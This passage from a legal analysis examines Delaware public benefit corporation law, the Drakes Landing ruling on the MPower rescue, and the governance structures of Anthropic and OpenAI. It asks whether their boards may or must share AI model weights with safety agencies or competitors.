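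The people who would benefit cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under section 365(b), directors do not owe anyone a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold a minimum stake.

Section 366 requires the company to send stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts about progress based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. A board that had set no objective for sharing technology could probably omit from the statement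 that it had turned down a safety agency's request.

Dorff (2025), in *A Strong First Step*, writes that most benefit corporations in the United States do not issue the reports they are required to, and that most states do not enforce the requirement. He also looked at the securities filings of several listed PBCs and found that none explained in any useful detail how its board would balance profit against purpose.

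### When the safe harbor applies

Under section 365(b), a PBC director satisfies their fiduciary duties if their balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe this as a business judgment rule written into the statute.

Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director with $2 billion of stock would lose $200 million if a transfer reduced the company's value by a tenth, but would normally still count as disinterested when voting against the transfer. A director who owned a large stake in the recipient would not count as disinterested when voting for it. The rule therefore makes it easier for a board to defend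 keeping its technology than sharing it.

Section 365(c) also protects directors who fail to balance at all. If they have no conflict of interest, that failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for purposes of an exculpation clause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors of a company with such a clause would therefore usually owe no damages for failing to balance. The protection covers only that failure, so it would not excuse directors who knowingly broke export controls.

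### The rescue of MPower

The first ruling on PBC directors' duties came in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), when Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the rescue of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower's debt terms required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had failed to raise new equity.

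Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held about $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock. Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors. The day before the deadline, the funds offered $20 million in financing, with an option to convert their debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round in 2021. Full conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85% and leave the other stockholders with about 15%.

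MPower's board approved the terms without the two Tilden Park directors, but left itself free to consider other offers. It then appointed a committee of three independent directors. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, told the adviser to look for a deal that would dilute the other stockholders less, and gave outside bidders nine days to make an offer. A group of existing stockholders offered to raise $20 million, but the adviser turned them down.

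The company's lawyer and its chief executive recommended a stockholder vote, and holders of more than half of the stock wrote to demand one. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a stockholder vote. By then the loan had grown to $28.1 million, and the funds had obtained seven board seats and a veto over new shares, new debt and mergers. Stockholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued the committee members for breach of fiduciary duty and the funds for helping them commit it.

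### Why the directors did not have to get the best price

The deal gave the funds control of MPower, so the Revlon duty to seek the best price for stockholders would have applied in an ordinary corporation. Cook held that it did not bind MPower's directors. A board cannot make price its only goal when a statute requires it to weigh two other interests.

He cited Leo Strine's *Making It Easier for Directors To "Do The Right Thing"* (2014). Strine pointed out that an ordinary board selling control may not consider which bidder would treat employees, customers or society best, and he thought freedom from this rule was one of the most important effects of the PBC statute. Suppose a rival offers $1.2 trillion for an AI company, an international safety project offers $1.1 trillion, and both are certain to complete the purchase. An ordinary board would have to choose the rival, but a PBC's board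 could accept $100 billion less and choose the project. Some lawyers call this freedom to refuse a higher bid a "sweet pill", according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026).

Cook was less sure how closely a court should review such a sale. A company's public purpose does not remove the pressures on directors who are selling control. He suggested that a court might apply what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. But he did not decide whether courts should use this test, and he said the stockholders would almost certainly have lost under it.

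He also cited a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and others, which suggested that a court might instead check whether the directors had reasonably tried to get the most total value from a sale. The court would defer to them on how to divide that value between stockholders and the public. A board could then favor a safer buyer but would have to explain why it had not asked that buyer to pay more.

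### Why the safe harbor ended the case

The stockholders had to allege facts showing that the committee's decision did not meet the conditions of section 365(b). They conceded that the three directors were disinterested, so the dispute was about whether the directors were informed and whether the decision was irrational.

Section 365(b) does not define "informed". Cook considered two standards, gross negligence and the stricter one of unreasonableness, and did not choose between them because the suit failed under both. The stockholders admitted they could not show gross negligence. Their complaint that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal concerned only the stockholders' financial interests. They alleged nothing about what the committee knew of the students or the company's mission.

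The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had not done any balancing. Cook rejected this because the argument was not in their complaint and they had no facts to support it. They could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing, but had not.

Cook treated the condition about sound judgment as a test for waste. He quoted an earlier decision under which a deal is waste only if the company gets "nothing whatsoever" in return, but MPower had received cash it urgently needed.

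The claim against the funds also failed, because directors who meet the conditions of section 365(b) have satisfied their duties, so there was no breach for the funds to aid. An exculpation clause only protects directors from damages, so a claim against an outsider can still proceed. An agency or competitor that received technology from a PBC would therefore have a strong interest in the board meeting the section 365(b) conditions.

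Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the decision. Cook was ruling on a weak complaint before any evidence had come out, and a higher court could disagree with him. He also did not consider whether the funds owed duties as controlling stockholders. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* stresses that the committee's independence, its advisers and its search for other offers were important to the outcome.

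Several law firms read the opinion as requiring stockholders to show that directors were uninformed about all three interests. Read literally, that rule would protect a board that studied the public benefit for months and never asked what a transfer would cost. A later court would probably not go that far, because directors cannot weigh a cost they have not looked at. Cook was explaining why a complaint about price alone was not enough, and did not have to decide whether directors who knew nothing about the price would be protected.

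### May a PBC's board share its technology?

*Drakes Landing* establishes, at least at the trial-court level, that PBC directors do not have to put price first when they sell control. The case leaves open whether they may give a model away, because MPower received money and did not give technology to anyone.

If the statute lets directors weigh the public benefit when they sell the whole company, it surely lets them weigh it when they share one of its assets. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that an informed, disinterested board with a rational purpose should have significant protection whenever it balances these interests. A PBC's board would therefore be fairly safe if it sold a model to a safety agency for half of what a competitor would pay. Its protection would be less certain if it gave the model away, because of the waste test.

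### Must it share?

Nobody asked Cook whether a PBC's public benefit could require it to give something up. Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests, but the duty to weigh a public benefit doesn't require them to choose it. A board could study an agency's request, conclude that the company needs the revenue to stay at the frontier and make AI safer, and refuse. Section 365(b) would protect that refusal on the same terms as a decision to share.

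Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a PBC, argued as a central concern that a PBC's directors would not have to put the mission first unless the charter said so. It called the ordinary balancing duty "toothless in practice" because only stockholders with significant holdings can enforce it and no reported case showed that any had.

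A stockholder might have a case if the directors refused to share the technology without considering the request, or if the charter named a benefit so specific that refusing would defeat it. Even then, a court might only order the board to consider the request properly. A founder who wants to oblige the company to share can write that obligation into the charter or a contract.

### May it ignore the stockholders' interests?

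A board that gives no weight to stockholders' financial interests appears to breach section 365(a), because it is not balancing those interests at all. This is an inference from the statute, as *Drakes Landing* did not raise the question. The stockholders there complained that the directors had undervalued their shares, not that the directors had ignored their interests for the sake of students.

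Directors can give the stockholders' interests little weight without ignoring them. If they estimate that a transfer will cost $100 billion, discuss that figure and decide that the reduction in danger is worth more, they have considered the stockholders' interests and decided against them. Section 365(a) sets no minimum share that the stockholders must receive.

It is unclear whether a court would act against a board that completely ignored stockholders' financial interests. Section 365(b) does not list balancing among its conditions, so directors could argue that the safe harbor protects any informed, disinterested and rational decision, even one that gave the stockholders' loss no weight. The MPower stockholders argued that directors who had not balanced could not use the safe harbor. Cook rejected the argument for lack of facts and did not decide whether it was legally correct. The stockholders'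 reading seems better, because otherwise the duty to balance would mean very little. Strine also described the safe harbor as protecting directors who balance in good faith.

Cook accepted that a stockholder might be able to show bad faith if directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the competing interests. But he noted that section 365(c) seems to block damages for such a failure when the directors have no conflict of interest.

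A charter may also change the directors' duties. Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that OpenAI Group's directors must ignore investors on matters of safety and security. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a charter can remove one of the three interests that section 365(a) requires a board to balance.

### Freedom without accountability

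Critics of the PBC say that it gives directors more power while making them answer to fewer people. Yosifon, who develops this point furthest, notes that the intended beneficiaries cannot sue, fewer stockholders can, and directors without a conflict are protected even from some claims of bad faith. He expects this to encourage bold risk-taking rather than gentleness. His example is an AI developer with an environmental mission whose board accepts calamitous local damage to power its training runs because it thinks faster AI will eventually help the environment. The same freedom would let a board cite humanity's interests to justify either giving away its best model or racing to build a more dangerous one.

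Yosifon wrote before *Drakes Landing*, but the case gives his argument some support. The committee handed control of a mission-driven lender to two investment funds, and the directors won without having to show that they had considered students. The stockholders were partly to blame because they had not asked for the records, but no student could have brought a better case.

Other critics want stricter rules, and Dorff describes several of their proposals. Dana Brakman Reiser points to Britain's community interest companies, which cap investors' dividends, and to Romanian social enterprises, which must devote a fixed share of their profits to their purpose. Brett McDonnell would accept far fewer PBCs in return for stronger enforcement. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, raises a problem specific to companies that began as nonprofits. The statute was meant to protect directors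 who move away from profit, but at these companies it can also protect directors who move towards it.

Dorff agrees that the balancing duty is hard to enforce, and he signed the letter that called it toothless, but he says the drafters chose weak enforcement deliberately. He thinks the law can reinforce a company's purpose even if courts rarely enforce the duty, because directors follow their lawyers' advice about what their job is, and because the form attracts employees, investors and customers who will hold the company to its promises. In his view, stricter rules might expose honest companies to a flood of meritless lawsuits and discourage others from trying the form, and he would rather have many companies that behave 10% better than a few perfect ones.

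This is a reasonable defense of gradual reform when companies can correct their mistakes. It is less persuasive for handing over model weights, because a board cannot undo the transfer if employees or customers later object.

Weak accountability can also harm the mission. Fried and Reiter cite Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors had the power to override the parent company, Unilever, to protect the ice-cream maker's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. The dispute cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted. An AI company's board that shared a model to make the world safer could similarly set back its mission if the recipient let the weights leak.

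### Versions C and D in a public benefit corporation

Suppose the company in the example offer is a PBC whose charter names the safe development of AI as its public benefit. In version C, the free transfer to an international agency, the directors could record that they think the public's safety is worth the $500 billion the gift might cost the stockholders. They would not need to claim that the gift would benefit the company.

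The waste test is the main obstacle. In version C the company gets "nothing whatsoever" in return, so if courts take the words Cook quoted literally, no free transfer could qualify for the safe harbor. The directors' best answer is that the test in section 365(b) is whether any person of sound judgment would approve the decision, and such a person would consider the benefit named in the charter. That benefit is part of the company's purpose, so a gift that advances it serves that purpose. Ordinary corporations may make reasonable donations, and it would be strange if a PBC had less freedom to give.

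This answer should work for free API access or an older model, but nobody can be confident that it would work for a $500 billion gift. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether the limits on the size of corporate donations apply to a PBC's gifts for its named benefit. A judge might also ask whether a sensible person would give away the weights if API access would achieve most of the same good, or if the loss would leave the company too weak to pursue its mission.

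The board could greatly reduce this risk by asking for something valuable in return, such as the agency's promise to share the flaws it finds, test the company's next models and protect the weights. A token payment of one dollar would probably not be enough.

Version D, the free transfer to a competitor, is easier to defend in a PBC than in an ordinary corporation, but still risky. A competitor is arguably among those "materially affected" by the company's conduct, so its interests might count in the balance. But a court would be unlikely to accept the competitor's profits as a justification for the gift. The directors would need to show how the gift serves the named benefit, for example because the competitor is about to release a dangerous model and has agreed to use the safer one instead. That agreement would also give the company something in return, so the deal would not quite be version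 D.

Without an agreement, the competitor could take the weights, remove the safeguards and release its own model anyway. The directors would have given up a large part of the stockholders' money for a benefit that depended on a rival's goodwill. If a court found that no sensible person would have approved this, section 365(b) would not protect the directors. A competitor that had knowingly helped them breach their duties could also be sued.

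## Anthropic: the trust, the founders' share and the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may openly weigh humanity's interests against the stockholders' when they decide whether to share a model. Its public stockholders have almost no say in choosing them. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board, and Anthropic's seven founders control the election of the rest.

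### What the charter promises

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In the first version, from 2021, the stated goal was "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026).

Both versions are too broad to settle whether Anthropic should give a model away. Directors who favoured a transfer would cite humanity's long-term benefit, while opponents could answer that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain AI, not to hand it over, and that sending weights to an agency with weaker security would be irresponsible. Either group could probably rely on the section 365(b) safe harbor if it had studied the question and had no conflict of interest.

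Anthropic has also set itself more detailed goals, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses its progress under five headings. The company plans to publish such a report every year, twice as often as the statute requires. Three of the goals are that the technical problems of AI safety are solved, that safety becomes a universal practice backed by law, and that everyone shares in AI's benefits. A board that gave a model to a safety agency could cite all three. But they are goals rather than promises, and none of the five headings mentions handing over technology.

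### Five classes of stock

Anthropic described its share structure in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, and kept the same structure in its amended filing of November 2. The shares began trading later that month. The "general vote" in the table covers most matters put to stockholders, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Financial stake |
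| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, and 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
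| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share gives control to the founders as a group. A majority of them, four while all seven remain, must agree on how to vote it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if they cannot agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Issuing more stock does not reduce the 50.1%. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

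Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares in all, so the seven founders together own about a tenth of the company. If a transfer cost a $1 trillion company $100 billion, their part of the loss would be about $10 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would reduce their part to about $2 billion, but they would still cast 50.1% of the votes. Founders with less money at stake have less self-interested reason to refuse a transfer, whether it is worthwhile or reckless.

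A draft of the prospectus defends the arrangement by describing Anthropic's founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Reuters quoted the draft in a story that Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

Laster blocked a similar plan at Cloudflare, but Anthropic's public investors would find it harder to object. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing stockholders to approve the founders' control before the offering. Anyone buying Class A shares in the offering could therefore read about the arrangement first.

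### A majority of one seat

Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held them in early October. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since May. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi.

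Under the prospectus, the Trust still elects a majority of the directors, and the founders' 50.1% normally decides who fills the other seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust and the founders can together elect every director.

The Trust's majority depends on a single seat. While that seat was empty, the other six directors could have split three to three over a transfer. The charter then in force would have let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust would face the same problem if it ever needed someone else's consent to fill its fourth seat and could not get it.

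The Trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Neil Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on security. None of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Fontaine and Stubbs could at least judge how well an international agency would protect the weights and how the US government might react.

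### Who would have to agree to a transfer

The trustees would probably hear about the example offer early. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The notice gives the trustees time to act, but not a vote. In the prospectus, Anthropic states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

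Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* story, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. It would probably have to do so through the directors it elects. The trustees could replace one of these directors if he or she planned to vote for a transfer they thought dangerous, but the new director would owe the same duties. A director who had promised before joining the board to vote a certain way, and who did not study the offer, would have trouble claiming the protection of section 365(b).

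If all seven directors attended, four votes would normally be enough, so the Trust's directors could approve a transfer against the wishes of both Amodeis. But some decisions may need more votes. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported in June that certain matters required a supermajority of the board. For matters listed in a secret agreement, an older version of the charter required the approval of either 61% of the directors or the preferred investors' director. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, one more than the Trust's directors have. The September 2026 charter no longer contained that rule, but the company's other agreements might.

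A formal majority on the board would be of little use without the founders' cooperation. The two Amodeis run the company, and engineers would have to prepare the weights, explain the training methods and perhaps work at the agency for a time. The board could dismiss executives who refused to help, but many of the staff might leave too. The founders' three directors could not approve the transfer without support from the Trust's directors, but if both groups wanted it, nobody else inside the company could stop them.

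Stockholders would vote only if the transfer amounted to a sale of substantially all of Anthropic's assets, and the Class F share would be enough to approve such a sale. It could not validate a gift, which requires a unanimous vote. The Class A votes would matter more if a founder had a personal interest, such as a promised post at the agency. Section 144 protects a deal that the disinterested stockholders have approved, and the founders' votes probably would not count toward that approval.

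The trustees could have conflicts too. Section 144's definition of a controlling stockholder includes anyone who has a majority of the votes in general elections of directors or who is entitled to choose most of the board. The founders' company and the Trust may therefore both be controlling stockholders. The trustees own no stock in Anthropic, so they would usually have nothing personal to gain, but a trustee who also helped to run the agency would be on both sides of the deal.

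After a transfer of the weights, the Trust could remove the directors it had elected, and the founders could vote out the others. Public stockholders could not remove any directors. Removing directors would not bring the weights back, so the power to remove them is useful mainly as a threat before the transfer.

### How the Trust could lose its power

Anthropic designed the Trust so that its trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time, as the company's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). But under "failsafe" provisions, which *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined in 2024, large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

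By September 2026 the charter itself contained no such override. It allowed the Trust's special stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only if the Trust and supermajorities of several classes agreed. From this, loops inferred that any other way to end the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret, and urged Anthropic to publish it. The company filed its trust and founder agreements with the prospectus a few weeks later, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

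Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus at length, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees vote through their Class E stock, which they lose if they go to work for a competitor. This rule reduces one risk in version D, in which the company gives its technology to a competitor for free, because employees who had already left to join that competitor could not use the stock to vote for the transfer.

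The Trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share ends when too few of them remain at Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. Public stockholders would also gain real influence over the remaining board seats at that point. A transfer that the founders could help block today might therefore come to depend on trustees whom none of them chose.

### The case for the Trust, and the Ben & Jerry's objection

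The PBC form does not make directors answer to the public, and Anthropic's argument for the Trust starts from that weakness. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that it wanted directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures" when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. An offer to hand over its best model would be such a juncture. Trustees who own no stock could support a transfer that cost the stockholders money, or oppose a profitable one that was unsafe. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

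Fried and Reiter doubt that such a check works. In their paper on Ben & Jerry's and AI companies, they argue that guardians with the power to override investors can both hurt the investors and defeat the mission. Unilever accepted such guardians when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. They were independent directors who chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them.

After the directors' 2021 decision on the Israeli licence, Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and seven US states sold almost $1 billion of its securities from their pension funds. Gioino puts the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. That figure probably overstates the loss the directors caused, because the shares also dropped in January 2022 over Unilever's unsuccessful bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. But the directors did not achieve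 their own aim, because the licensee ended up with permanent rights. Unilever later separated from its ice-cream business.

The paper's other example of failure is OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's design because a supermajority of its investors could end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried told Gioino that trustees who feared dismissal would "push things in a certain direction" but would back off if investors strongly objected. He also warned that needing the trustees' agreement would slow down a company in a fast-moving business. By this reasoning, the Trust might secure free API access for an international agency but not the free transfer of a model worth half the company.

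The paper came out before Anthropic published its prospectus, and the founders' share weakens the paper's case for preferring Anthropic. Everyone except the founders now has 49.9% of the general vote together, so outside investors cannot form a simple majority without the founders. Unless some provision counts the investors' votes separately, only the founders and employees can discipline the Trust. Most of them own ordinary stock and would lose money from a bad gift. But many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they may accept a bigger loss than a pension fund would.

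The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is also less exact for a transfer of technology. Unilever could reverse the decision of Ben & Jerry's guardians because it still owned the brand. Nobody could reverse the delivery of model weights, so Anthropic's directors might achieve their aim even if everyone else in the company objected. The harm to the mission would come later if the founders and employees responded by ending the Trust, because the company would then decide what to do with its next, more dangerous model without an independent check.

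Three companies are too few to show whether guardians usually fail, as Fried partly acknowledges. He told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

### What Anthropic told investors

On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic calls its governance "novel" and describes its directors' balancing duty. It also warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes and that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

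These warnings help protect the company against claims that it misled buyers about who controls it. They do not release the directors from their duties, but they would make a stockholder's complaint less sympathetic. Unlike eBay when it bought into craigslist, Anthropic's investors knew from the start that profit was not the company's only purpose.

However, investors can know that a company will sometimes forgo profit without expecting it to give away its main product. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a company that does not fully maximize profits, but thinks it understates how much Anthropic would pay for safety, to make the company sound like a normal business. A stockholder who sued over a $100 billion gift could argue that investors had expected Anthropic only to turn away some customers or delay a release.

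The prospectus would also support some versions of the offer better than others. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to bring in outside evaluators on its own, but will slow the development of more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too. That position is close to the reasoning behind version B, in which rivals make binding commitments in return for the technology. It is harder to reconcile with version C, in which Anthropic would give up its advantage even though its rivals had not slowed down.

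Version D would conflict with what Anthropic told investors about how it competes. Its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, which it calls "closing the loop", and it warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Directors who gave a competitor the company's training methods would give away the know-how behind that plan. A stockholder would quote the warning to argue that no sensible person could have approved the transfer.

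### The stock set aside for the public

Anthropic has already committed a large block of stock to public purposes. Its Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, which Lichtenberg puts at roughly 5% of all the company's stock. Bilanz reports that the fund may donate to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. For the $1 trillion company in the example offer, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, about 17 times the $3 billion tax ceiling in the earlier example of corporate giving.

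The fund suggests that Anthropic's board thinks a PBC can give on this scale. It is still a weak precedent for giving away a model, because the cost to the other stockholders is easy to calculate and investors in the public offering could factor it into the price they paid. The loss from a transfer of weights might be anything from a small fraction of the company's value to most of it, and investors would learn of it only after buying their shares.

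The fund might make a transfer easier to defend, though. It could pay Anthropic for a licence on an international agency's behalf, which would make version C more like version A, the sale for a fair fee. The money would come from stock the other investors had already given up. A court might object that Anthropic was only paying itself, so the fund would need trustees or managers who could refuse the deal. Even then, $50 billion would cover the loss of a year or two of exclusivity in the earlier example, but not a transfer that cost half the company's value.

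### Contracts that a transfer could upset

Anthropic's agreements with its investors and suppliers may limit a transfer more than its duties to public stockholders do. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, and Amazon's funding also depends on milestones. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, normally at 9% interest, instead of cash rent for its chips. The published versions of these agreements black out many terms, including Google's revenue targets.

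A revenue target does not forbid Anthropic from sharing a model, but it could make sharing much more expensive. If a competitor used the model's weights to take Anthropic's customers, the company might miss a target and lose funding just as its income fell. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing and has $131 billion on hand. A board that ignored those bills would not be properly informed, and if the company could not pay them, it could no longer pursue its mission.

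The directors would also have to check for outright restrictions. Anthropic has a credit agreement, and lenders commonly require borrowers to get their consent before disposing of important assets. Depending on its wording, such a clause might not cover a licence to a copy of the weights, but it would probably cover an exclusive licence. A large investor's consent would be particularly awkward to obtain if the investor was also a rival. Google sells its own Gemini models, so it might object to version D if another company was the recipient and welcome it if Google was.

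## OpenAI: the foundation's control and the promise to assist a rival

In 2018 OpenAI promised that under certain conditions it would stop competing with a rival and start helping it. Keeping that promise would be much like version D of the example offer, the free transfer to a competitor, which is the hardest version to defend under ordinary corporate law.

The promise is in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from OpenAI Group's corporate charter, the certificate of incorporation it filed with Delaware. The OpenAI Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that a late race to build AGI might leave companies without time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI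 would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or say who would judge which projects qualify, and people at the company have quarreled over such comparisons. According to Fried and Reiter, before the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he had reportedly clashed with board member Helen Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic.

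OpenAI could assist a project without giving it model weights, for example by lending engineers or computing power. Version C would normally fall outside the promise, because an international agency that only tested other developers' models would not be building AGI. The promise also does not apply if OpenAI builds AGI first. Altman has said he expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to a September assessment by Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the open letter on OpenAI's restructuring.

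### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI still had the Charter, including the promise, on its website in September 2026, but Not For Private Gain found little public sign of how the company now regards it.

In April OpenAI published a newer set of principles that left the promise out, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. The omission fits what Altman had written earlier that month. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. On that view, helping one project finish first would give it the power he wanted no one to hold alone. In June OpenAI (2026) said five core principles guide its work, starting with democratization.

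OpenAI seems to have stopped emphasizing the promise without withdrawing it. Withdrawing it would be awkward because the agreement with the California Attorney General requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter. A duty to publish a promise is weaker than a duty to keep it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that goes a little further, which is that the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission.

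### Whether anyone could enforce it

A rival that met the conditions of OpenAI's promise would have a weak case for enforcing it. The rival would have given OpenAI nothing in return, and OpenAI left the terms to future agreements. Courts are reluctant to write such terms for the parties.

The promise once had firmer legal support. The operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit company, quoted by Lawfare, put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation does not contain the promise. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the promise would be legally binding only if the company added it there.

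The attorneys general are in the best position to act. They could argue that if OpenAI ignored a qualifying rival, it was not using the Charter's principles. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office has called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI could answer that the rival was not careful enough, or not close enough to AGI, and a court would have little basis for overruling that judgment.

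The promise would be more useful to directors who wanted to keep it. If stockholders sued them for helping a rival, they could point to OpenAI's public 2018 statement that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Anyone who invested later could have read that statement before investing.

### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, with a cap on what investors could earn. In December 2024 it proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed for changes, and OpenAI completed a different plan on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, but the new plan removed the cap. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*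 had listed the cap and the promise to assist other developers as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome.

The restructuring gave the Foundation 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, as well as the power to remove them.

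The other stockholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, but only with two-thirds of the votes that the Foundation does not hold. If votes are proportional to ownership, they need Microsoft's support, because the rest hold only about 64% of those votes. The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so stockholders who objected to a transfer could disrupt the board but not take it over.

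Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the Foundation has a lot of money at stake. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The restructuring also gave it a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If OpenAI were the $1 trillion company in the example offer and a transfer halved its value, a 26% stake would lose $130 billion. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission, so they would have to ask whether the transfer would do more for humanity than the Foundation could have done with that money.

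Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The Foundation also put Christiano on the committee and made him a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

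OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets. Giving away a copy of the weights is probably not a sale, for the same reasons that it probably needs no stockholder vote under section 271. Even if the Foundation's approval were necessary, most of the directors giving it would already have voted on the transfer as directors of OpenAI Group.

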